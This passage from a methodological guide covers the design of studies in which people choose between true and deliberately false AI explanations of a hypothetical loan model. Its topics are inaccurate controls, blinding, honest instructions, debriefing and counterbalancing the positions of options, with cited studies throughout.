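| Income £50,000, no missed payments, savings £20,000 | Scores 12: approve | Scores 9: approve |
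| Income £20,000, two missed payments, savings £10,000 | Scores −1: refuse | Scores −2: refuse |
| Income £30,000, one missed payment, savings £25,000 | Scores 5.5: refuse | Scores 5: approve |

The first two decisions don't help, because both lenders would have made them. The third shows that £20,000 can't be enough, because the lender refused someone with the same income, the same record and £25,000 in savings. Researchers can check their examples by writing down a few formulas under which the false statement would be true, then making sure the displayed decisions rule them out. They should usually leave out the exact case that the statement describes, because including it would let participants simply look up the answer.

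Researchers could also let participants type an application into the model and see its decision. One query is enough to test a counterfactual. The result depends on whether participants make the effort to test it, which researchers can check in the query log. A participant who tests the false explanation, sees the application refused and still prefers that explanation is not choosing based on accuracy. Chen and colleagues propose studying people who can ask a system follow-up questions, but they did not try it. Participants with free access to the model can use it instead of the explanation, so researchers may want to limit the number of queries or allow them only before the explanations appear.

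Finally, researchers can move the task to an artificial domain, such as a machine that sorts imaginary minerals by made-up properties. This removes beliefs that could make one statement sound better than another. With loans, for example, someone may prefer the true statement because they already thought that income matters more than savings. Participants would still need examples or queries to learn which mineral properties matter, because the change of domain gives them no information about the model.

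| What participants have | What a preference for the true explanation shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case and the explanations | The true one sounds more convincing | It isn't evidence about accuracy |
| The model's formula | People choose the truth when they can calculate it | Real users don't have the formula |
| Past decisions | People learned how the model behaves and used what they learned | They may already have believed the true statement, or the examples may teach too little |
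| Queries | People choose the truth when they can test it | Testing takes effort and can replace the explanation |
| Past decisions in an artificial domain | People learned from the examples, with little help from existing beliefs | The result may not carry over to real decisions |

For a study of loan explanations, past decisions are usually the best choice, and the baseline is the answers of people who haven't seen those decisions.

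### How well people do when they can check

Even when people have all the information they need to judge an explanation, they may distinguish only weakly between good explanations and bad ones. The best-known evidence is a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues on the "seductive allure" of neuroscience. Participants read psychological findings, each with an explanation that either gave a cause or merely restated the finding. Some explanations of each kind also mentioned brain scans or brain regions that were irrelevant to the argument. Readers could tell that an explanation was circular by comparing it with the finding above it.

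All three groups (81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts) rated the good explanations higher than the circular ones, but irrelevant neuroscience made the circular ones more satisfying to novices and students. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, compared with 0.88 and −0.28 in the original study. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's judgements.

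Other superficial features have similar effects. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested 322 people and found that longer explanations were more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews earlier work and reports that people also like explanations with more causes and explanations that only name the phenomenon. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment in which people compared good and bad explanations. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

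A circular explanation is closer to a placebic explanation than to a false counterfactual, so these studies don't show how often people would notice a false statement about a model. They do suggest that expectations should be modest, because in the replication a flaw visible on the page lowered ratings by only 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. A false counterfactual is probably harder to recognise, since participants can do so only by connecting it with something they saw elsewhere.

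Experts can also check an explanation against their knowledge of the subject. In *Fool Me Once?*, by Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI whose suggested findings were right 70% of the time. Depending on the round, they saw no explanation, a map highlighting parts of the image, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained.

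When the combination of suggestion and explanation was misleading, such as a wrong suggestion with a fairly accurate explanation, highlighted maps made clinicians 4.9 percentage points less accurate than they were without an explanation. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, maps and text together made them 4.3 points more accurate. Text alone had neither effect, and it helped the clinicians least to tell good advice from bad. Yet they ranked text highest of the four versions on average and maps lowest, and they thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

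Clinical correctness is also different from accuracy about the model. Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia because of a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. An explanation that mentions the label is true of the model but makes no medical sense. Doctors who know nothing else about the AI would probably prefer a false but medically plausible explanation that mentions a cloudy patch in the lung. Recruiting experts doesn't let participants see how the model works, and it can make them worse at spotting the false explanation if the model works in a way that experts would find strange.

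Baer and colleagues' study of line charts with highlights of varying correctness came closer to giving people access to a model's behaviour. Each line varied randomly and had other peaks and valleys about as large as the one that mattered, so participants couldn't rely on common sense or close inspection and had to learn from the practice charts.

Even when the highlights were in exactly the right place, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the test answers correctly, and most of the others scored close to chance. When only 70% or 55% of the highlight was in the right place, nobody got more than 75% right. So the group averages hid a split between people who had worked out how to use the highlights and people who hadn't.

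A preference study could easily have the same split. If 45% of participants learn enough about the lender to recognise every false statement and the rest guess, participants will choose the true statements 72.5% of the time. That is the best possible result with those participants and that training, though it might disappoint a researcher who expected close to 100%.

People who have learned little may not realise it. In the two groups with the least correct highlights, participants' predictions were barely better than chance, yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct highlights. But each participant saw only one level of correctness, so the study doesn't show which highlights they would have chosen if they had seen them side by side.

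### When people notice the error and don't mind

Participants may also recognise that an explanation is wrong and choose it anyway. This happened in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, where an AI agent searched a simulated disaster area for victims. A language model explained the agent's moves using either decision rules that the researchers had extracted from the agent's behaviour (the new method) or examples of the agent's past moves (the comparison).

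People's odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about 14 times as high with the new method as with the comparison. But when they compared the two kinds of explanation directly, in 81 pairs, they had no clear preference. In follow-up interviews, some admitted that the comparison's explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing, but they liked it as much or more because it could have been right for an agent with a different strategy. The paper doesn't report how many people said this.

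The same study asked participants to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations, and concludes that people can't reliably detect invented information. The evidence for that is weak. Participants' odds of marking an error were 1.6 times as high when the explanation contained one, but the uncertainty range runs from about 0.25 to 10 times, so they may have been very bad at finding errors or quite good at it.

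Researchers can test whether participants fail to notice a false explanation or simply don't mind it by asking two questions about each pair of explanations: "Which would you rather receive?" and "Which is true of this lender's model?" If 80% answer the second question correctly but only 52% prefer the true explanation, people can spot the falsehood and mostly choose on other grounds. If both figures are 52%, there is no sign that they can spot it. Researchers should collect all the preferences before asking about truth, because participants will learn from the second question that some explanations are false.

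### How false the control should be

Two controls, one slightly wrong and one very wrong, are more informative than one. A longer series of increasingly wrong explanations shows roughly how large an error must be before people start to notice it.

Baer and colleagues could grade correctness by moving a highlight sideways, but they note that counterfactuals would need a different method. A counterfactual is either true or false, so researchers can instead vary how far the changed input falls short of the claimed result, while keeping the wording the same. In the next table, four applicants each have one missed payment and £10,000 in savings, and the lender has refused them all. Participants choose between the same two statements each time. "With no missed payment you would have been approved" is true for all four applicants. The other statement is "With savings of £20,000 you would have been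 approved." The results in the last column are invented.

| Applicant's income | Score with savings of £20,000 | Statement about savings | Chose the statement about the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,000 | 6 | True | 55% |
| £32,500 | 5.5 | False by 0.5 points | 57% |
| £30,000 | 5 | False by 1 point | 66% |
| £25,000 | 4 | False by 2 points | 78% |

Both statements are true in the first row, so its 55% is a baseline that measures how much people like the statement about the missed payment for reasons other than accuracy. The share rises above this baseline by 2 points when the other statement is slightly false, by 11 when it is more clearly false and by 23 when it is badly false. With enough participants, the researchers could conclude that the study detects errors of one point on the lender's scale, but it would be unclear whether it detects errors of half a point.

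Using only the applicant on £32,500 would have made participants look unable to tell true from false, and using only the applicant on £25,000 would have made them look good at it. A preference for shorter sentences or for the topic of missed payments is also unlikely to explain the rise, because the sentences are the same throughout the series.

The applicants get poorer down the table, so participants might still be guessing that a poorer applicant needs more than a little extra in savings. A group that sees no past decisions can test this. If its choices rise just as steeply, the participants are using common sense about lending rather than knowledge of this lender.

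A series needs to cover the range where people's performance changes. In Baer and colleagues' study, people did no better with 70% correct highlights than with 55%, and the researchers could rule out a difference of 10 points or more. If they had tested only those two levels, they might have concluded that correctness makes no difference. A sensible series for counterfactuals includes a version that nearly everyone given the formula would reject, a version that misses by about as much as real methods do, and one or two in between.

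Researchers who want participants to judge a whole method can instead vary how many of its explanations are false. One group might see a method whose counterfactuals are all true, another a method with 85% true, and a third a method with 70% true. This is closer to using a real method, which may be right about most cases and wrong about some. But participants have to read many explanations before they can notice the difference between 85% and 100%, and someone who forms an opinion after the first three may do so without having seen a false one.

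### Piloting the control

A pilot should confirm that participants can detect the false explanation before the main study relies on it. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on their measure of precision. They took questions the model had answered correctly and forced it to explain the answer it had rejected. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations and 83.4% for normal ones, so the measure could detect a large difference in quality. They didn't test whether people preferred the normal explanations. The forced ones would make a poor control for that test, because they support wrong answers to general-knowledge questions and many readers would know the answers were wrong.

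For a preference study, the pilot needs groups with different amounts of information. One group gets only the cases and explanations, as in the check with outsiders in the previous section. A second group gets the past decisions planned for the main study, and a third gets the formula. The first group should split about evenly between the true and false explanations, the third should nearly always identify the true one, and the second should fall in between.

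About 50 people per group is enough to find serious faults, such as a statement that even people with the formula get wrong, but too few for fine comparisons. With one choice per person, the result could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Väth and colleagues had also tested a single psychological finding on their own students in most years from 2008 to 2022, with 887 students in all. Results varied a lot from year to year, and a clear preference for the good explanation emerged only after about 400 students.

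The pilot should include every item in the main study. In Väth and colleagues' online experiment, average ratings differed about as much between psychological findings as between good and circular explanations. A false counterfactual that works for one applicant may fail for another, perhaps because the other applicant's details make it seem more natural. Researchers can drop or rewrite such items, provided they do so before the main study.

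Asking people in the pilot how they made their choices also helps, but their answers will understate what they know. Of the 23 people who did best with Baer and colleagues' fully correct highlights, only 12 could name the pattern that the AI used. Nine named a different one and two reported none. Researchers who counted only people who can state the lender's rule would miss many who can apply it.

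### What it means when participants fail

If participants in the main study choose true and false explanations equally often, the groups from the pilot help to find out why.

| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| People often fail even with the formula | Participants aren't paying attention, can't do the arithmetic or have misunderstood the question | Improve the instructions, test comprehension or recruit different people |
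| People succeed with the formula but fail with past decisions | The task doesn't teach them enough about the model | Show more relevant decisions, add practice with feedback or use a simpler model |
| People reject badly false explanations but accept slightly false ones | The control is too subtle for this study | Add a more obviously false version, and report the smallest error that people noticed |
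| People identify the true explanation but don't prefer it | They care more about something else | Nothing, if the study was designed to measure preference |

More than one of these can apply at once, and the average score may not distinguish them. Participants could choose the true explanation 60% of the time because 20% of them know the lender's rule and the other 80% guess, or because everyone has a weak hunch that is right three times in five. If each person judges 20 pairs, the first case produces a small group with nearly perfect scores and a large group scoring around 10, while in the second most people score close to 12. Better training might help the people who are guessing in the first case. In the second, everyone may have noticed something, and a larger error would probably make it easier to see.

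## Hiding which explanation is which

Participants can recognise a false explanation from what they have learned about the model, but they can also pick up hints from the researchers, the labels or the layout. Blinding removes those hints by hiding which method produced each explanation and, in a study with an inaccurate control, which explanations are false. Participants may still work out which are false from the model's behaviour, since the study tests whether they can.

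The researchers need blinding too, because anyone who knows the answers can influence the results without meaning to.

| Who | What they shouldn't know | What could go wrong if they did |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Which method produced an explanation, and whether it is false | They might favour the researchers' own method, or reject the control without considering it |
| The person running the session | Which explanation on the page is the true one | Their tone, gestures or answers to questions could steer the participant |
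| People who select the cases | What the explanations for each case say | They might pick cases that suit the new method or make the false explanation easy to spot |
| People who code written answers | Which explanation the writer chose | They might read a vague comment as evidence that the writer noticed the error |
| People who analyse the data | Which explanation each label stands for | They might settle on the exclusions or tests that give the result they hoped for |

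### Favouring the researcher's own work

In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how much people favour something they believe the interviewer made. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, either students at an elite science institute or drivers of auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis). An interviewer played a short music video on two phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. In most interviews, she said one phone used her new video player, although both had the same player.

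In the first experiment, the two clips were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the one on the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other, and 56 saw no difference. In the second, the researchers made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. The interviewer either claimed the phone with the worse clip as hers or claimed neither phone.

| Participants | Who claimed the worse clip | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Saw no difference |
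|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer with a translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

According to the paper's abstract, people preferred the interviewer's version even when it was obviously inferior. A majority preferred it only among the drivers who met the foreign interviewer, and their split of 27 to 19 could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The change from 4 to 27 is much better evidence that her claim affected their answers. Dell and colleagues couldn't tell whether the effect was larger with the foreign interviewer because of her social status or the translator.

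The worse clip was much like an inaccurate control, except that nearly everyone could see what was wrong with it. A false counterfactual is harder to spot, so a hint about who made which explanation could easily influence participants more than the error does. In a study of explanations, the hint would also usually favour the true one, because the researchers' own method produced it and the control is a deliberate fake. Participants would then reject the control because of the hint, and the study would seem able to detect inaccuracy when it couldn't.

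Asking participants for their reasons may not expose the problem. After watching two identical clips, one student told the interviewer that her player had "a better frame rate". Dell and colleagues concluded from such comments that people seemed to believe the interviewer's version was better, and weren't just being polite.

A label can have a similar effect without a researcher in the room. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour or font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of people preferred the version labelled "new", depending on the product. The researchers rotated the labels between the versions, so the difference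 in appearance can't explain the preference. People who were keen on technology showed the bias too. Researchers should therefore keep phrases such as "our new method" out of the whole study, including the advertisement and the consent form.

Just mentioning AI can also change what people expect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which some participants believed an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles. There was no AI, but the belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, even after they had done the puzzles. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even when the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

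The effect on performance isn't consistent, however. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that the promise of AI support raised expectations of an input device but didn't change people's performance or their ratings of the device, possibly because they were used to such devices. In *Evaluating Interactive AI*, Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024) describe a workshop that taught researchers to include placebo controls for such effects.

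These expectations are a bigger problem in some designs than in others. If participants choose between two explanations and believe the same AI wrote both, their expectations apply to both and shouldn't favour either. But if one group gets AI explanations and another gets none, only the first group expects help. Researchers can then give the second group a placebic explanation, or ask both groups beforehand how well they expect to do.

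### Blinding the research team

The easiest way to avoid having to blind the person running the session is to run the study online, where a computer can present the explanations and record the answers. If the study has to take place in person, someone who didn't develop the method can run it, with the explanations on a screen or printed pages that only the participant can see. Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from any particular design.

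The smart-environment study, *From Facts to Foils*, was more exposed to this problem because the researchers had developed the counterfactual explanations themselves and interviewed personal contacts face to face. Participants ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactual ones, so there is no obvious sign that they tried to please the researchers. The researchers explained the difference between the two types only after the rankings were complete. Participants then rated each type as a whole and could no longer change their rankings to match.

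Bias in choosing the cases can decide the result before anyone takes part. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, cite a criticism that researchers often show explanations only for the model's correct predictions. With an inaccurate control, the person choosing cases could also favour applicants for whom the false statement sounds silly. A computer can avoid both problems by drawing cases at random from all those that meet rules set in advance. If a person has to choose the cases, they should see the applications and the lender's decisions without the explanations.

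Whoever writes the false explanations will know which ones are false, but they can give the finished pairs to a colleague in random order and keep the answer key from everyone else until the analysis. If the team drops or rewrites items after the pilot, it should follow rules set beforehand, because the person with the key may be tempted to keep the pairs that worked best.

People who code written answers should see only the text. Suppose a participant writes, "This one made more sense given what I'd seen." A coder may count this as recognising the error if they know the participant chose the true explanation, but as vague if they know the participant chose the false one. High agreement between two coders doesn't solve this, because both may know which explanation was chosen and share the same bias. Researchers who use a language model as a coder should leave the participant's choice out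 of the prompt for the same reason.

Researchers often replace the names of the methods with neutral labels such as X and Y before the analysis. This does little to hide which explanation is the control, because an analyst who sees that people chose X 80% of the time can guess. A safer approach is to write the analysis program using data with randomly scrambled labels, and to settle the exclusions and tests before running the program on the real data.

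### When an explanation gives itself away

Removing a method's name doesn't help if participants can recognise its output. A program might produce "With savings of £30,412 you would have been approved", while a person writing the control might use round numbers. After a few pairs, participants could tell the two sources apart without thinking about the lender. Matching the wording prevents much of this, but differences between two real methods can be harder to remove.

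Pafla and colleagues reduced one such difference when they compared human and machine explanations of an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Some explanations highlighted words in the text. People had highlighted about 15 words on average, whereas the machine methods scored every word, so the researchers highlighted only the 15 words that each method scored highest. The machine's highlights could still be more scattered than a person's, but participants could no longer recognise them by the number of words highlighted.

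Some papers call a study blind without saying what was hidden. *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (Taschdjian, 2020) uses the word for a study in which 120 people chose the best explanation of why a laundry robot had folded a shirt inside out. The options were a sentence, some icons and a chart. There was no point in hiding the format, because it was part of what the study compared, but the paper doesn't say who was blind to what. A report should state who was blind and what information each of them lacked.

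Even a neutral label can be a problem if it stays the same throughout. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, tested explanations of a model that sorts news headlines into four categories. Each explanation gave an altered headline and the model's category for it. In two surveys, a total of 75 volunteers guessed the model's category for the original headline. The researchers' own method, CAT, also listed topics the alteration had added or removed, such as hockey.

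According to the paper, participants were blind to the method. In the first survey, however, each method had a fixed name (Explainer A, B or C), and the instructions pointed out that Explainer B gave extra information. Three people left comments praising Explainer B, which was CAT, and one of them also called Explainer A "pretty bad". They had formed an opinion of each explainer without knowing who had made it.

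Fixed names were reasonable for part of this survey because participants also rated each explainer as a whole. Chemmengath and colleagues also included a version of CAT without the topics, as Explainer C. It had the same format as Explainer A, a rival method, and people guessed the model's category significantly better with Explainer C than with Explainer A. The topics can't explain that difference, although a growing dislike of Explainer A might have contributed to it.

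With an inaccurate control, a fixed label can make people seem much better at detecting errors than they are. Suppose a participant judges 20 pairs and has a one-in-five chance of spotting the false explanation in each. If they guess when they don't spot it, they choose the true one 60% of the time on average. But if every false explanation is labelled "Explainer A", they can choose Explainer B in every later pair once they have spotted one, and their average rises to about 90%. The extra 30 percentage points come from the label, because the participant is no better at spotting errors.

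In a forced choice, researchers can avoid this by labeling the explanations only "left" and "right" and shuffling their positions. If they also want opinions of each method as a whole, they can collect them at the end, or from a separate group that sees only one method.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

Dell and colleagues mention several techniques that psychologists use to disguise a study's purpose or detect participants who have guessed it, including questioning participants afterwards. A researcher could ask, "What do you think this study was about?", and then, "Did you think the researchers wanted you to prefer any of the explanations? If so, which?" The open question should come first because the second one suggests an answer.

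Participants who liked an explanation may assume that the researchers favoured it, so a link between preferences and guesses doesn't prove that the blinding failed. Mentions of a specific clue, such as strange numbers or a difference in length, are more worrying.

Testing the explanations on people outside the study gives clearer evidence. The researchers can show them a few examples from each method, then a new example, and ask which method produced it. If 100 people make one guess each, between 40 and 60 correct answers would be consistent with chance. If 80 are right, participants could probably recognise the methods too, and the outsiders can say which differences they noticed.

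The earlier check with outsiders who have seen none of the lender's past decisions serves the same purpose for true and false explanations. Participants who have seen those decisions should do better than chance at telling the two apart, so their success isn't a sign that the blinding failed.

If an experimenter runs the sessions in person, they should also guess after each session which explanation was true. An experimenter who is right much more than half the time has either learned the answers or worked them out, and may have passed them on to participants.

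Including pairs in which both explanations are true makes the study's purpose harder for participants to guess and doesn't require lying to them. The study may need such pairs anyway to measure preferences for things like larger sums.

### What to tell participants about accuracy

The instructions have to give participants a reason to consider accuracy without telling them which explanations to reject. Here are four possible wordings.

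| Instruction | Is it honest? | Effect on the study |
|---|---|---|
| "All the explanations are factually correct." | No, if there is an inaccurate control | Participants have no reason to look for errors |
| "The AI wrote all the explanations." | Not if the researchers wrote the false ones | Both explanations appear to have the same source |
| Nothing about accuracy | It contains no false statement, but people may assume the explanations are true | Shows whether people notice errors without a warning |
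| "Some of the explanations may be wrong. We will tell you which at the end." | Yes | Shows whether people notice errors when they know there may be some |

*From Facts to Foils* used the first instruction, which was honest in that study because every explanation was meant to be correct. In a study with an inaccurate control, the same instruction would be a lie, and participants who believed it might dismiss a real error as their own misunderstanding.

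Pafla and colleagues used the second. They asked 136 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right, and told them all that the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them. They did this because people often consider predictions fairer and more trustworthy when they think a human made them. A "human" label therefore can't explain why participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. The researchers also introduced the AI in neutral terms and didn't reveal that half its answers were wrong.

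Researchers studying counterfactuals can often get the same benefit without lying. If one computer program fills in the template for both the true and the false explanations, they can truthfully say that a program produced them all. They shouldn't say that the explanations describe how the lender's model works, because the false ones don't.

The fourth instruction is best for most studies. It is honest but doesn't identify the false explanations, so participants still have to find them. However, it makes participants more suspicious than ordinary applicants would be, so the study may overestimate how often people notice errors in real life. This suspicion applies to both explanations in a pair, so it doesn't favour the true one unless participants can tell which it is.

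To learn how people react without a warning that the explanations might be false, researchers could warn only half of the participants. If 70% of the warned participants choose the true explanation, compared with 55% of the others, people can detect the errors but often don't look for them. The unwarned group needs more ethical care because nobody has told them that the explanations might be false.

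Researchers can hide which explanations are wrong without deceiving participants, as long as participants know that some may be wrong and agree to take part on that basis. Telling them that every explanation is correct, or that an AI wrote something a researcher made up, is deception. Saying nothing about accuracy falls in between, because people reasonably expect researchers not to present false information as fact. Researchers should show the exact wording to an ethics board before the study and explain why a more open version wouldn't work.

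### Lasting effects and debriefing

Participants may remember a false explanation after the study. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled*, with approval from their university's ethics board. They split 160 people into four equal groups and gave each group a different kind of help with sorting photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's answers were always right, but one group got explanations that justified them with features of the wrong style. Participants then sorted six more photographs without help and described each style in their own words.

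| Help with the first photographs | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| AI's answer and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| AI's answer and an incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues say in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but the evidence is weaker than that. The nine-point gap between the groups with correct and incorrect explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and they acknowledge in the results that the data don't support their hypothesis. People who had read incorrect explanations still scored 11 points higher than on an initial test, and did about as well as people who had seen only the AI's answers.

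Slightly better evidence suggests that the false explanations affected what people believed about the styles. The group that read them described the styles significantly worse than the group that saw only the AI's answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), though not significantly worse than the other two groups. With 40 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate lasting effect, so researchers shouldn't assume that false explanations are harmless.

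Debriefing is an easy precaution. Telling participants that "some of the explanations were false" is not enough, because they won't know which ones to disregard. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research showing that misinformation can keep affecting people even after a correction. A better debriefing shows each false explanation again, along with what the model would really have done. For the refused applicant, it could read: "We told you that savings of £20,000 would have led to approval. This was false. The model would still have refused the loan."

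The debriefing should also say whether the lender is real. Otherwise, a participant in a loan study might use what they read when applying for their own loan. An artificial task, such as sorting imaginary minerals, carries much less risk because nobody will need to do it again.

If the study involved deception, participants should be able to withdraw their data once they know about it. Pafla and colleagues told people at the end whether they had been deceived and asked them to confirm their consent. Participants should get the corrections before they leave, even though some may pass the answers on to people who haven't taken part yet. Researchers can ask them not to, and can check whether later participants do suspiciously well.

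They can also check that the correction worked by asking one more question, such as whether savings of £20,000 would have been enough. Anyone who still says yes can see the correction again, with the lender's formula and the applicant's score.

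## Shuffling positions and order

Participants who don't know which method wrote an explanation can still favour it because of where or when it appears on the screen. Researchers use the word "shuffling" for two separate precautions against this. One varies the positions of the explanations within a comparison, and the other varies the order in which participants see the cases and comparisons.

### Left and right

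Suppose 200 people each choose once between an explanation from method A and one from method B. They like the two equally, but being on the left raises an explanation's chance of being chosen from 50% to 60%. If A is always on the left, it is chosen 120 times out of 200. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only about 6 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006), so the researchers would wrongly report a clear preference for A. If A is on the left for half the choices, it is chosen in 60% of those and 40% of the others, which averages to 50%.

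Real biases in this kind of task may be smaller. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators compared two AI-written replies to the same prompt. The second reply won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first 36.5%, so the second won about 53% of those that weren't tied. The annotators may have favoured whatever they read last, or the stronger AI models may have written more of the second replies. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they didn't know whether the models were evenly spread over the two positions. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analyses another set of human comparisons, in which the positions were random and people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, though opposite biases in different people may have cancelled out.

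Researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming its direction, because the favoured position varies between studies. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* describes a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) found that people shown two consumer items in quick succession were more likely to choose the first. People also don't always favour what they look at first. In *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation*, players of an on-screen game looked first at the top row in 68% of rounds, but they cooperated more when the cooperative option was on the bottom row.

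### What shuffling leaves behind

Shuffling stops the bias from helping one method, but the biased choices remain in the data as noise. Suppose the 10-point advantage arises because 20% of people always click on the left option and the other 80% choose on the merits.

| Views of the people who choose on the merits | A wins when on the left | A wins when on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 60% | 40% | 50% |
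| 70% prefer A | 76% | 56% | 66% |

In the second row, careless clicks reduce a real preference of 70% to 66%. Detecting the weaker preference takes over 50% more choices. If everyone clicked on the left, A would win exactly 50% of the time, and the study would look like a fair test that found no difference.

Researchers can measure how much of this has happened by recording the position with every answer. The position effect is half the difference between the two middle columns, or 10 points in both rows. Without that record, a 50% average could mean that people were indifferent or that they never read the explanations.

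The record matters even more when a language model stands in for participants, for example in a pilot. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports on AI judges that saw each pair of texts in both orders. Position alone decided about 40% of the pairs in the typical run and 84% in the worst. Researchers can show an AI judge the same pair in both orders and set aside the pairs on which it chose a different text the second time. People would remember the first time, so researchers usually have to compare different participants instead.

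### How to assign the positions

The simplest procedure is for the computer to place A on the left or right at random, with equal probability, for each pair. This works well over a whole study, but individual participants can get lopsided sequences. With 20 pairs each, about 4 participants in 100 would see A on the same side at least 15 times. If one of them always clicked on the left, they would seem to strongly prefer or reject A.

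Counterbalancing sets the positions in advance so that each participant sees the true explanation on the left in exactly 10 pairs and on the right in the other 10. A participant who always clicks on the left then scores exactly 50%. The order of the positions should be random, because a participant who noticed that they alternated could pick the true explanation without judging either one.

For each case, the true explanation should also appear on the left for half the participants and on the right for the other half. Researchers can do this by pairing participants and giving both the same list, with left and right swapped throughout for one of them. Otherwise most participants might happen to see the true explanation on the left for one case and on the right for another, and the two cases would seem to differ in difficulty.

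Showing three explanations on one page takes a little more planning, because the middle position may be at a disadvantage. According to *Position biases in sequential location selection*, people favour items at the beginning and end of a menu, mainly when the menu is vertical. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, describe a similar pattern for options presented one after another. The first three rows below form a Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column.

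| Participants | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | Control |
| Group 2 | B | Control | A |
| Group 3 | Control | A | B |
| Group 4 | Control | B | A |
| Group 5 | A | Control | B |
| Group 6 | B | A | Control |

With only the first three groups, each explanation would be in each position equally often, but B would never be immediately before A. This could matter if an explanation looks better or worse depending on which one came before it. Groups 4 to 6 reverse the orders in groups 1 to 3, completing the set of six possible orders. The number of participants should then be a multiple of six.

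Four explanations, such as A, B, a placebic control and a false one, have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough if researchers choose them carefully. If the explanations are numbered 1 to 4, the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 put each explanation once in every position and once immediately after each of the others.

### The order of cases and comparisons

If every participant sees the cases in the same order, researchers can't separate the effect of a case's content from the effect of its position, because people learn and get tired as they go. In the earlier series of applicants, for example, a statement about savings was more clearly false the poorer the applicant was. If everyone judged the applicants from richest to poorest, the share choosing the true explanation might rise because the errors were getting bigger or because people were getting better at the task.

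The usual remedy is to give each participant a new random order. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, did this with 207 people who predicted whether a model would place someone's income above or below $50,000. They judged 40 cases with feedback and counterfactual explanations, then 40 more without either. The researchers shuffled the cases within each phase for each participant, and the answer buttons for each case. Accuracy rose from 79.5% in the first phase to 82.9% in the second. Participants may have learned from the first phase, but the second phase used different cases, which may have been easier.

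The order of cases within the first phase may also have affected how much people learned. The 40 cases consisted of eight sets of five similar people. In all three groups of participants, accuracy tended to be higher for sets whose members appeared close together. The strongest correlation between accuracy and the size of the gaps between a set's members was −0.69, but with only eight sets, even that could be chance. The possible effect is still a good reason to save the order each participant saw, since a random order can help some people learn more than others.

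If a participant sees A's explanation of a refusal beside B's, and later sees the same explanation beside the control, its familiarity may lead them to prefer it or to guess that it is the genuine one. A second Latin square can prevent this by giving each participant a different set of cases for each comparison.

| Participants | Cases 1–10 | Cases 11–20 | Cases 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A against B | A against control | B against control |
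| Group 2 | A against control | B against control | A against B |
| Group 3 | B against control | A against B | A against control |

No participant sees the same case twice, but across participants every case appears in every comparison. The computer can then shuffle the 30 pairs for each participant, as long as the control doesn't change how people judge A against B.

### How a false explanation affects later answers

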